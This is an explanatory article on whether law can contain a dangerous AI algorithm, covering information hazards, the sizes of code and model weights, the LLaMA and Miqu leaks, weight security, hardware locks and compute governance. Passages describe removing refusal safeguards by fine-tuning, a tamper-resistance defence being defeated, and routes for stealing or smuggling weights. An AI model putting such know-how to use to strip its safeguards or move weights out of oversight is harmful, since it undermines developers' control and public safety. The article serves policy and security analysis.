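# Whether Law Can Stop a Dangerous AI Algorithm from Spreading

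## What is the argument that a dangerous AI algorithm could not be contained?

An algorithm is a method of computation that can be written in words, mathematics or code. In artificial intelligence, the word mostly refers to methods for training a model (the program that then answers questions or writes software) and running it afterwards. Some writers on the risks of AI think that one such method could be dangerous in itself, because anyone who knew it could build a system capable of enormous harm. The argument that no law could contain it is that the method might fill only a few pages, and people could copy it in seconds, carry it over a border in their heads and use it on machines they already owned. Governments would have nothing to guard comparable to uranium, which is heavy and hard to enrich.

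If this argument is right, laws that restrict AI research are either useless or a step towards surveillance on a scale that few countries would accept. If it is only partly right, the usefulness of such laws depends largely on which part is right.

### What would be spreading

People who talk about "an AI algorithm" getting out may mean any of four things. The first is an idea, such as the design that a single research paper described in 2017 and that developers have used for large language models ever since. The second is source code, which is the idea written as a program that people can read and edit. The third is the weights, the numbers that training produces, of which a large model has billions. The weights and the code that runs them together make up the working model. The fourth is the running system, which is the weights and code loaded onto physical chips in a building.

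Turning the idea into a running system mostly takes compute, the computing work or hardware that a task needs, which engineers count in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Someone with only the idea must still write the code, gather data and pay for the compute to train the model, whereas anyone who has the trained model's weights only needs to pay to run it.

The usual vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or may spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition concerns risk, as the research group Convergence Analysis stresses in a guide to the concept, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can count as a hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group also warns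 against applying the label to a whole field such as biology.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, and a demonstration that something is possible can be enough to prompt others to pursue it. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because a person looking for ways to do harm has a vast number to consider, and defenders who talk mainly about viral attacks show him which one looks promising.

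In Bostrom's scheme, code and weights count as data, and a training method described in general terms is an idea. A government list of published papers that are now banned would create an attention hazard. Bostrom says clumsy suppression often backfires this way, as when *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But he does not discuss a leaked AI algorithm. He treats AI chiefly as a "development hazard", the risk that progress in some field brings capabilities with bad consequences, and he says he is cataloguing harms and leaving policy for later.

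### The premises

Written out, the argument has six premises.

1. The algorithm is small: a person can set it down in a few pages or a short program.
2. Whoever has it can use it with ordinary means, on hardware and with skills that many people have.
3. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves little for anyone to see.
4. Nobody can undo a release, because recovering some copies does not recover the rest.
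5. Secrecy fails in time even without a leak, because other researchers find the method for themselves.
6. Law works by deterring people, detecting those it does not deter, and removing what they hold, and it cannot reach everyone.

Therefore no law can contain a dangerous algorithm.

A dangerous algorithm is not impossible to contain merely because the law cannot reach everyone who holds it. Burglary law does not reach every burglar, and nobody concludes that it cannot protect houses. The argument also needs the premise that a single holder out of the law's reach is enough for disaster. Some of the literature adds a similar premise. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. According to the paper, the refusal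 of even one nation to cooperate in regulating AGI might lead to catastrophe, and making only some AGIs safe is not enough.

The premises also describe two ways a dangerous algorithm could spread. It could leak from the laboratory, which is dangerous because it is small, easy to copy and impossible to recall. Someone else could also rediscover it, which even perfect security would not prevent. Bostrom suggests that it may be infeasible to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond the enemy's level, and that information may leak faster as the gap between the two sides widens. This suggestion bears on both leaks and rediscovery, but he offers it as a possibility, without data.

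Ideas, code and weights do not fit the premises equally well. An idea seems to fit most of them. Copying it means telling somebody, no court can order a person to forget it, and a stranger may think of it next year. But an idea does not obviously give its holder the ability to do anything with it by ordinary means. Code is nearly as small and as easy to copy, but it has the same weakness, since a training program cannot train a model without the compute to run it. Weights are ready for use, and their release is just as final. But they are large files, which are harder to move unnoticed, and a rival cannot rediscover them by thinking and has to pay for his own training run. A running system, with its building and power supply, hardly fits the argument at all.

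The argument needs something that is both small and ready to use. On the face of it, a training algorithm is small but still has to be run to produce a model, and the finished model's weights are large. Both conditions would be met if somebody found a training method efficient enough for a home computer to complete, which the AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks possible, or if the weights of a dangerous model became small enough.

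### Who has argued this, and how far they went

Three texts come up when people trace the argument, and each of them claims less than the full version.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, responds to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called in 2000 for the "relinquishment" of technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis argues that any legal version of this proposal would fail because states want the military advantage and a treaty would need verification, which international bodies cannot manage even for nuclear weapons. He thinks verification would be far harder for AI. A nuclear bomb uses few technologies and requires substantial infrastructure, whereas many routes lead to strong AI, researchers will probably find more, and people can do the research "in a garage", or at least in institutions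 no richer than colleges. Joy had also proposed a sort of Hippocratic oath for computer scientists. McGinnis answers that many would refuse it, that governments would not let their own scientists keep it, and that even a willing scientist could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

This argument is about research, mostly by rival states. McGinnis does not discuss a compact algorithm leaking, copying, or releases that nobody can undo. He calls a verified global treaty a "nonstarter", but says only that a ban on a country's own residents would be "difficult" to enforce, "at least at current levels of technology". He also thinks governments can act, and wants them to fund research into "friendly" AI, through expert panels like those of the National Institutes of Health, so that safer systems get a head start on the others.

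Leading AI research no longer looks much like work done in a garage, and some writers doubted that picture early on. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat the point from McGinnis and the economist James Miller that AGI is easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, but add that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, summarises a related argument that the legal scholar Matthew Scherer made in 2015, that AI could be open to regulation after all because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in its development.

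Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey contains more of the premises than McGinnis's essay, though they are scattered over many pages. According to the survey, AGIs may be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so they could spread quickly once they exist. A conceptual breakthrough might let them run on far less hardware. A footnote illustrates how fast code can travel with the Slammer worm, malicious software that infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Regulators would also have trouble defining what they were regulating, because attempts to distinguish AGI from narrower AI have failed.

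The two authors are nevertheless "generally supportive of regulation", on the grounds that states have brought many technologies under international rules and that an arms race would be among the worst outcomes. They reject relinquishment, which means giving up the technology altogether, because they know of no general-purpose technology that humanity has abandoned for good. One proposal in their survey is that narrow AI systems could help enforcers by searching the results of mass surveillance for signs of forbidden projects, though they recognise that such surveillance is ethically problematic and politically unlikely.

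Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, comes closest to the modern form of the argument in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), which discusses alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. AI systems are "mostly made up of ideas", he argues, so even if the first superintelligent ones are perfectly safe, other people will use those ideas to build less safe ones, out of incompetence or because they have different notions of safety. He thinks nuclear non-proliferation can plausibly be enforced because weapons require a lot of capital and fissionable material is hard to get. In AI, better ideas and falling compute costs mean that a system which takes massive resources today will cost "tuppence tomorrow". His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took a large team and a lot of money to build. Within a few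 years, small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets.

Nielsen's version of the premise about ordinary means differs from McGinnis's garage example, because Nielsen concedes that the means are extraordinary now but claims they will become ordinary. One example does not show how quickly this will happen, or whether a cheap copy of an older system would still be dangerous once better-funded developers have built better ones. His argument is also not a legal one. He thinks that making every such system safe forever would require an "all-seeing surveillance regime", which he calls a fraught path, but he does not claim that control is impossible.

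In the same essay, Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple instructions with which a bright teenager could destroy the world for $10,000 and a month's work. He means this as a question about physics and about what people can already build. It bears on AI because a superintelligent system might find the answer. A recipe for ruin would meet all six premises by definition. The dispute is over whether an AI training method could ever be one.

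More recently, *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that new results spread quickly because AI researchers publish openly and a single social media message can reach millions of people within hours. Officials could not inspect every paper before publication without very stringent laws. *Why a research ban?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts much of this but still calls for a ban. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. It argues that the research should stop before consumer hardware can train powerful AI, because after that point control will be more onerous and fail sooner. By its estimate, for which it gives no evidence, a ban on publishing new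 algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and leave the police to deal with the rest.

### Four things that "restrict" may mean

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What could a policy banning AGI look like* distinguishes a policy that makes the work illegal from one that stops everyone, including intelligence agencies, from doing it. The commenter notes that American export rules once made it illegal to send strong encryption software abroad, and the software went abroad anyway. A government that restricts an algorithm might be trying to prevent every copy, delay the spread, reduce the number of people who have it, or stop those people from using it. The argument is not equally strong against all of these goals.

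The argument that a dangerous AI algorithm could not be contained is strongest against the goal of preventing every copy. Easy copying, irreversible release and imperfect enforcement are enough to defeat that goal, and they apply to nearly any short text, dangerous or not. The argument is much weaker against the goal of delay, because anyone who says secrecy eventually fails accepts that it works for a while. The remaining questions are how long the delay would last and what anyone would do with the time. Physicists kept some nuclear methods secret for years, and biologists who tried to withhold results had mixed success.

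Reducing the number of people who hold a dangerous method may lower the risk of catastrophe even if a single holder could cause one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people could get hold of the method and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster in any given year. The chance of disaster that year is then about 63 percent. If the law deterred 99.9 percent of them, leaving a thousand, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. The weak point is the assumption that the remaining thousand are like the others. Law tends to deter cautious people first, so those who remain may be the most dangerous, or may work for a hostile state beyond the reach of domestic law.

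Whether a government can stop people from using a dangerous algorithm depends almost entirely on the hardware it requires. If it needs thousands of specialised chips, the government can monitor the chips even when the method is public. But if a home computer is enough, stopping use becomes about as hard as preventing copies. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing relies on a small number of expensive, centralised chip factories, which regulators could easily target and nobody could develop in secret. They also report that Anthony Berglas had gone further and proposed that governments outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. He later told them he no longer believed that anyone could restrict hardware effectively or otherwise prevent the creation of AGI.

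## How small are AI code and model weights, and can copying be stopped?

The argument's first premise, that the algorithm is small, is true of methods and code but much less true of weights. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models, is about fifteen pages long, and one line of algebra expresses the design's central operation. A hundred kilobytes of plain text, or roughly thirty pages, is a generous allowance for describing a new training method.

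Training code need not be much longer. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with about 600 lines of code, or a few tens of kilobytes. It relies on far larger software libraries, but anyone can download those. A company that trains on thousands of chips needs much more code of its own, but even a million lines, at forty characters each, would take up only 40 megabytes.

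Model weights are much larger than code. Developers commonly store each parameter, a number in the model, in two bytes (16 bits). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral put the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. At two bytes each, one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which a connection of 1 gigabit a second can transfer in about 4.4 hours. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to half a terabyte and cuts the transfer time to about 1.1 hours.

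The table sets these figures beside the smallest and largest versions of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta made in 2023.

| What someone copies | Approximate size | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph stating an idea | 1 kilobyte | 0.008 milliseconds |
| A full description of a method | 100 kilobytes | 0.8 milliseconds |
| A million lines of code | 40 megabytes | 0.3 seconds |
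| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters, 16 bits | 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours |

These times assume ideal conditions, and many people have slower lines. Uploading the 2 terabytes from home at 20 megabits a second would take more than nine days. But a portable drive of that capacity fits in a pocket, so even a very large model's weights are easy to move for anyone who already has them and is in no hurry. Sending them over a network, however, is slow enough and involves enough data for the network operator to notice. A written method is some 20 million times smaller than the full set of weights, too small for the operator to notice in this way.

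### How far weights can shrink

The gap in size between a method and a model could narrow. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, lists several techniques that make models smaller. Quantisation stores each number less precisely, as in the 4-bit example. Pruning deletes parameters that contribute little, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Kembery expects some shrinking in the short term but says progress may hit a ceiling. He also says small models would be easier to hide from oversight that relies on detecting large amounts of computing.

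Compression can reduce a model's performance, and Mistral warns users of the 4-bit version of Mistral Small 4 to expect worse results on long inputs. Distillation produces a different model, which may lack whatever ability made the original dangerous. Even so, Mistral has already released a family of open-weight models ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the smallest would take up 1.5 gigabytes and could be sent over a gigabit connection in 12 seconds.

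One popular model design reduces the computing needed but not the size of the model. Mistral Large 4 contains 128 specialised subnetworks, or "experts", and uses only four of them at each step, plus one that is always on, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. About 52 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time. Anyone copying the model still needs all trillion parameters, because different inputs use different experts. The outlet also reports that every example in Mistral's documentation runs the model on eight graphics processors, which puts it beyond a home computer for now.

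### Why nobody can recall a released file

Copying a file leaves the original in place and produces a second one that works equally well. Unlike recovering a stolen painting, recovering a stolen file does not ensure that the thief no longer has it. A court can order someone to delete a file, and the person may well obey, but nobody can prove that the person has no other copy. The order also does not bind a stranger who downloaded the file the day before.

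The copies also tend to end up with many hosts in many countries. A hosting company will usually act on a legal notice that is valid where it does business. The owner then has to find the next host, which may be in a country where the owner has no right to have the file removed. Meanwhile, users who already have the file can upload it again.

Peer-to-peer distribution needs no central host. In BitTorrent, a widely used example, a "torrent" file lists the pieces of a much larger file, with a fingerprint for checking each one. People who want the large file download pieces from others who have them and pass on the pieces they have already received. The torrent is tiny even when the large file is terabytes in size, so any website can host it, and deleting it from one website does not interrupt the people exchanging pieces.

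This leaves little time for a legal response. Suppose that everyone who holds the 2 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 passes on one copy every 4.4 hours. The number of copies would double each time, reaching about a million after twenty doublings, in under four days. Real spread would be far slower, because few people have the storage or the interest. But if a court took a month to act, everyone who wanted the file would have had time to get it.

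Encryption makes it hard to stop copies in transit. It scrambles a file with a secret key, so that the file looks like random data to anyone without the key. Most internet traffic is already encrypted, to protect things like bank details. A network operator can still see roughly how much data passes, when, and between which addresses, but cannot see the contents. Two terabytes leaving a laboratory overnight should attract attention for its size alone, but 14 gigabytes arriving at a house looks much like a video game download, and the operator could not tell 100 kilobytes of text from an email. A law ordering operators to block a dangerous model would therefore require them to identify files they cannot read.

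Inspection works better on the sender's or recipient's computer, because someone has to decrypt the file to use it. Police who seize a computer while it is running the model can see what it is doing, but they need a suspect and a separate warrant for each one.

### LLaMA, March 2023

The best-documented case of escaped weights involves Meta's LLaMA models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters and beat the older GPT-3 on all twenty tasks in Meta's tests. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, on 24 February 2023 Meta offered the models to researchers in universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta decided on applications case by case and said the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

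About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. It was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak, and acknowledged only that some people had tried to get round the approval process. The files may also have leaked by another route, as a developer known as shawwn, who published a tool for downloading LLaMA, told a reporter that he had taken them from Facebook itself and not from 4chan.

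People were soon running the model at home. In a 4 March post reproduced in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, one user reported that he had downloaded the model by torrent and loaded the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Expensive gaming cards had that much. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that ran 4-bit versions of the model on ordinary laptops.

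Within days of the leak, Meta began sending takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent one to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about shawwn's tool. Other users had already made many copies of his repository, and the contractor stated that most or all of them also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

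One letter removed 403 repositories. But shawwn's repository held a short script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves, so removing it didn't affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded. Such a takedown may also be temporary. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who contests one gets the material back after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. Every notice also relied on the claim that Meta owned copyright in the weights, which is open to dispute.

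The licence made little difference to anonymous users of a message board, but it did affect people who cared about complying with it. The university group that built the Vicuna chatbot from LLaMA that same month had a reputation to protect. It at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so that users had to obtain the originals themselves. Anyone with the torrent could combine the two in minutes.

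Meta does not seem to have regarded the leak as a disaster. It said it would not give up its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*), and in July it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. A company that was already giving the files to outside researchers, and that soon published a better model, had little reason to pursue every copy. The case is good evidence that takedown notices do not retrieve weights, but we can't infer much from it about how far a determined government could reduce the number of people who keep them.

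A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when somebody uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a file to its recipient. Tracing may discourage other employees from leaking models, but it does not retrieve copies that are already out. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but he did not demand removal.

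Both leaks began with someone outside the developer who had received the weights, or at least a way to download them, so we can learn little from them about how well a company can guard a model it never hands out.

### Guarding weights before they leak

If nobody can recall a copy, one response is to prevent the first one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that once weights or critical algorithmic insights reach malicious actors or the public, "preventing their use becomes very challenging". They recommend protecting the weights and insights, restricting open releases, and in some cases not training the model at all. The institute favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

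The standard guide to protecting weights is a 2024 report that Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They list 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a software flaw, and define five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. A laboratory at level 1 can withstand amateurs, and one at level 2 can withstand professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by leading state agencies. A laboratory at level 5 could probably withstand even those agencies' highest-priority operations. The report's recommended first steps include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights.

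The large size of the weights makes them harder to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced stricter security for its newest model, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If such a limit were 10 megabits a second (an invented figure), stealing 2 terabytes over the network would take eighteen and a half days, during which somebody might notice. At the same rate, a 100-kilobyte description of the training method would take less than a tenth of a second.

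It is harder to establish how secure AI laboratories are today, because companies publish few details that outsiders could check. Anthropic aimed its 2025 measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most capable states. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for securing weights as of "medium" readiness, meaning that it would still take significant effort to put into practice. A year later, Scher (2026) noted in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that software that monitors for confidential files leaving a network is already widespread in companies and in classified government work. Letting outside inspectors oversee it on researchers' machines would be new. A government that wanted AI laboratories to reach level 5 would therefore be asking for more than any of them has publicly shown it can do, though nothing about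 how computers work rules it out.

This kind of security also protects only models whose owners want to keep them private. It would not have stopped Mistral Large 4 from spreading, because Mistral gave the weights away. A law restricting such releases would have a clear target, because a company that publishes weights does so under its own name. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to such restrictions.

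### Locking the weights themselves

Other proposals would make weights less useful once they get out. One is to tie a model to particular hardware, so that a thief would also need the right machine. The developer might encrypt the weights so that only chips with a matching secret key can read them, or adapt the model's arithmetic to one kind of chip so that it runs badly on others. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of this technique as "low", the grade they give to techniques that have no working prototype or have important aspects still undefined. The developer also has to train the model before locking it, so a thief could avoid the lock by taking the earlier version.

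Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new material. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure is for the model as released, and the licence permits further training. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

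Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes. A method that Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024 simulates attacks during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa's team reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attacker's fine-tuning setup could defeat the defence.

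Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to hold up better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. It is also unclear what to filter out if the danger lies in a general ability, such as programming, rather than in knowledge of one subject. Barnett and colleagues rate models that resist fine-tuning as "low", the same rating they give hardware locks.

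The entertainment industry has spent decades on a similar problem. It uses digital rights management (DRM), techniques that let a customer play a film or a song but not copy it. DRM has a poor record. In its most famous failure, a short program called DeCSS unlocked DVDs. In a 2002 paper on the "darknet", Peter Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft explained why they expected such systems to keep failing. They assumed that some fraction of users will always manage to get any widely distributed item into a form that people can copy, that others will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections will link them all. DRM that stops 99.99 percent of customers therefore still fails, because anyone who breaks it can supply copies to the rest.

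The comparison is fair for locked weights that a developer releases to the public. The customer's machine has to unlock the model to run it, so the secret is somewhere inside equipment the customer controls. The comparison is weaker for AI in general, because a film must reach the viewer, but a developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and send back only the answers. Most people use the leading commercial models this way, and Barnett and colleagues give this kind of controlled access their highest rating for readiness. A determined customer can collect answers and use them to train an imitation, a method called distillation, but the customer has to pay for a training run and may get a weaker model.

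### Why none of these techniques protects an idea

Each of these techniques depends on a property of weights that a method lacks. Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. Hardware locks and controlled access work, to the extent that they do, because weights are useful only while a machine is running them, and the owner can choose the machine. Resistance to fine-tuning belongs to one particular set of weights, so someone who knows how the developer trained the model can train another without that resistance, given enough computing power.

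A laboratory can encrypt the document that describes its method, but the people who develop the method have to know it. They take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, and may need only a few sentences to convey the main point to a colleague who knows the field. Barnett and colleagues list the security of algorithmic secrets among their measures, again with a "medium" rating. In practice that mostly means old methods of keeping secrets that depend more on people than on technology: telling fewer people, dividing the work so that few of them know all of it, and binding them by contract.

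The authorities have some chance of finding an idea in use. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search warrant may turn up records, and he suggests that AI systems could review a laboratory's code and flag a new training algorithm. Both measures require knowing where to look. Other researchers may also discover the same idea independently. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

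## Would someone who had the algorithm be able to use it?

The argument's second premise, that anyone who has the algorithm can use it with ordinary means, is false of the strongest AI models so far. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a fair test because the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained the model. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). A reader of DeepSeek's account who owned eight of these chips would need about forty years to repeat the run. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took far more computation, with 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips.

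Someone who had the algorithm would also have to collect and clean trillions of words of text, and find engineers who can keep a large cluster of chips working together. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier AI development, and says the skills needed to advance it are rare.

### Chips as a control point

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it needs. Kembery quotes Girish Sastry and colleagues, who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count chips and work out how big a model their owner could train. A government can also intervene at the chip factories, which Gwern Branwen thought easy to target. The amount of computing in a planned training run gives a rough idea of the model's abilities before it is trained.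 The European Union's AI Act uses this measure to place extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Compute governance works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of chips. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, matching the best models of 2024 would in 2029 cost about as much as a family car. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP would miss such a model. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring more universities, small firms and eventually private owners under supervision.

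### Inventing a method takes less than using it

Limits on chips might also slow the invention of better methods, if inventing them takes many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original papers, how much computing the experiments for each one used. About half used less hardware than eight H100s, the finding that Scher cites, and about half used less than roughly 10^21 FLOP in total, the amount used to train GPT-2. A quarter took almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing some of them required a lot of hardware for a short time.

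The transformer is on his list. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could repeat every experiment in the paper in about three and a half hours.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically. His figures probably understate the computing that invention takes, since they leave out failed experiments and the later work of proving that an idea holds up in large models. They also leave out whatever the closed companies have not published. The computing behind a typical innovation has grown by a factor of about two and a half a year, and if hardware needs keep growing at their own past rate, the median innovation of 2028 will need around a thousand H100s. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would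 presumably use them more carefully, and might turn to methods that suit small machines.

Someone who invents a method may not be able to benefit from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how the benefit of an improvement depends on the size of the training run. Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, and a new one reaches the same level with C/f(C), so that f(C) is the factor by which switching reduces the compute needed. If f(C) is the same at every size, the improvement reduces a hobbyist's compute needs by the same factor as Google's. If f(C) grows with C, developers with more compute benefit more.

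Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with various improvements removed, and compared them with an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the transformer. Most improvements gave a gain that did not depend on size, generally less than a factor of two each. But the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the team estimated that switching to transformers gave a gain of about 350 times. In 2022, researchers adopted a better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more data, which added a factor of 3.7. Those two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

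The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the team got the figure of 350 by extending a curve far beyond the models it trained. A small error in the curve's slope would change the figure considerably. Still, other evidence also suggests that such gains are larger at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and reports that some improvements of this type did little or even hurt performance in small models.

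Barnett and Gundlach measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Eight chips were more than enough to invent the transformer but are far too few to get the most out of it. Barnett's result therefore supports the premise that outsiders will rediscover a secret method, while Gundlach's weakens the premise that they could then use it. Gundlach and colleagues add that a small laboratory might not recognise an important discovery, because its advantage would hardly show until somebody tried it at scale. They therefore expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially, and by more than Barnett expects. Restricting research while leaving chips alone looks less promising. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as moderate evidence that this would fail, presumably because developers with growing budgets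 would keep getting new gains from methods that everybody already knows.

This should reassure regulators only up to a point. The smallest runs in Gundlach's comparison used about 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can do in under half a minute. Someone with eight H100s has far less compute than OpenAI, but enough for much larger runs than those.

### How long would eight chips be too few?

Eight H100s cost a few hundred thousand dollars, within reach of a small company or a rich individual. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the eight chips can do

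8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP in a year.

The largest run in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 5,000 times more. If better methods divide the computing needed for a given level of ability by r every year, the owner of the eight chips can match that run's level of ability after log(5,000)/log(r) years. That time depends heavily on r, and estimates of r vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is slightly less than a threefold reduction each year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 2.1-fold reduction a year over the same period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a reduction of severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, a range that includes a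 sixfold rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Years to close a 5,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 11.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 7.8 |
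| Within the range given by Epoch AI | 6 times | 4.8 |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 3.1 |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because the groups measured different things. Ho's team used more than 200 test results on how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of the team worked, acknowledges that this leaves out skills such as programming and mathematics. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into something that can solve problems. Developers improved post-training a great deal between 2023 and 2025, though some of the apparent gain may come from tuning newer models to do well on the tests.

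The choice of models also matters. MIRI drew its line through the most efficient models of their time. The estimate's author conceded on LessWrong that starting from inefficient models such as Grok was a weakness, but replied that the reductions are still 16- to 26-fold a year at levels of ability where no such model appears.

The estimates are also uncertain. In the published version of their paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or a rate of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Every rate in the table falls within that range. The lower figures have some independent support. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates from different sources, all between 3 and 4 times a year.

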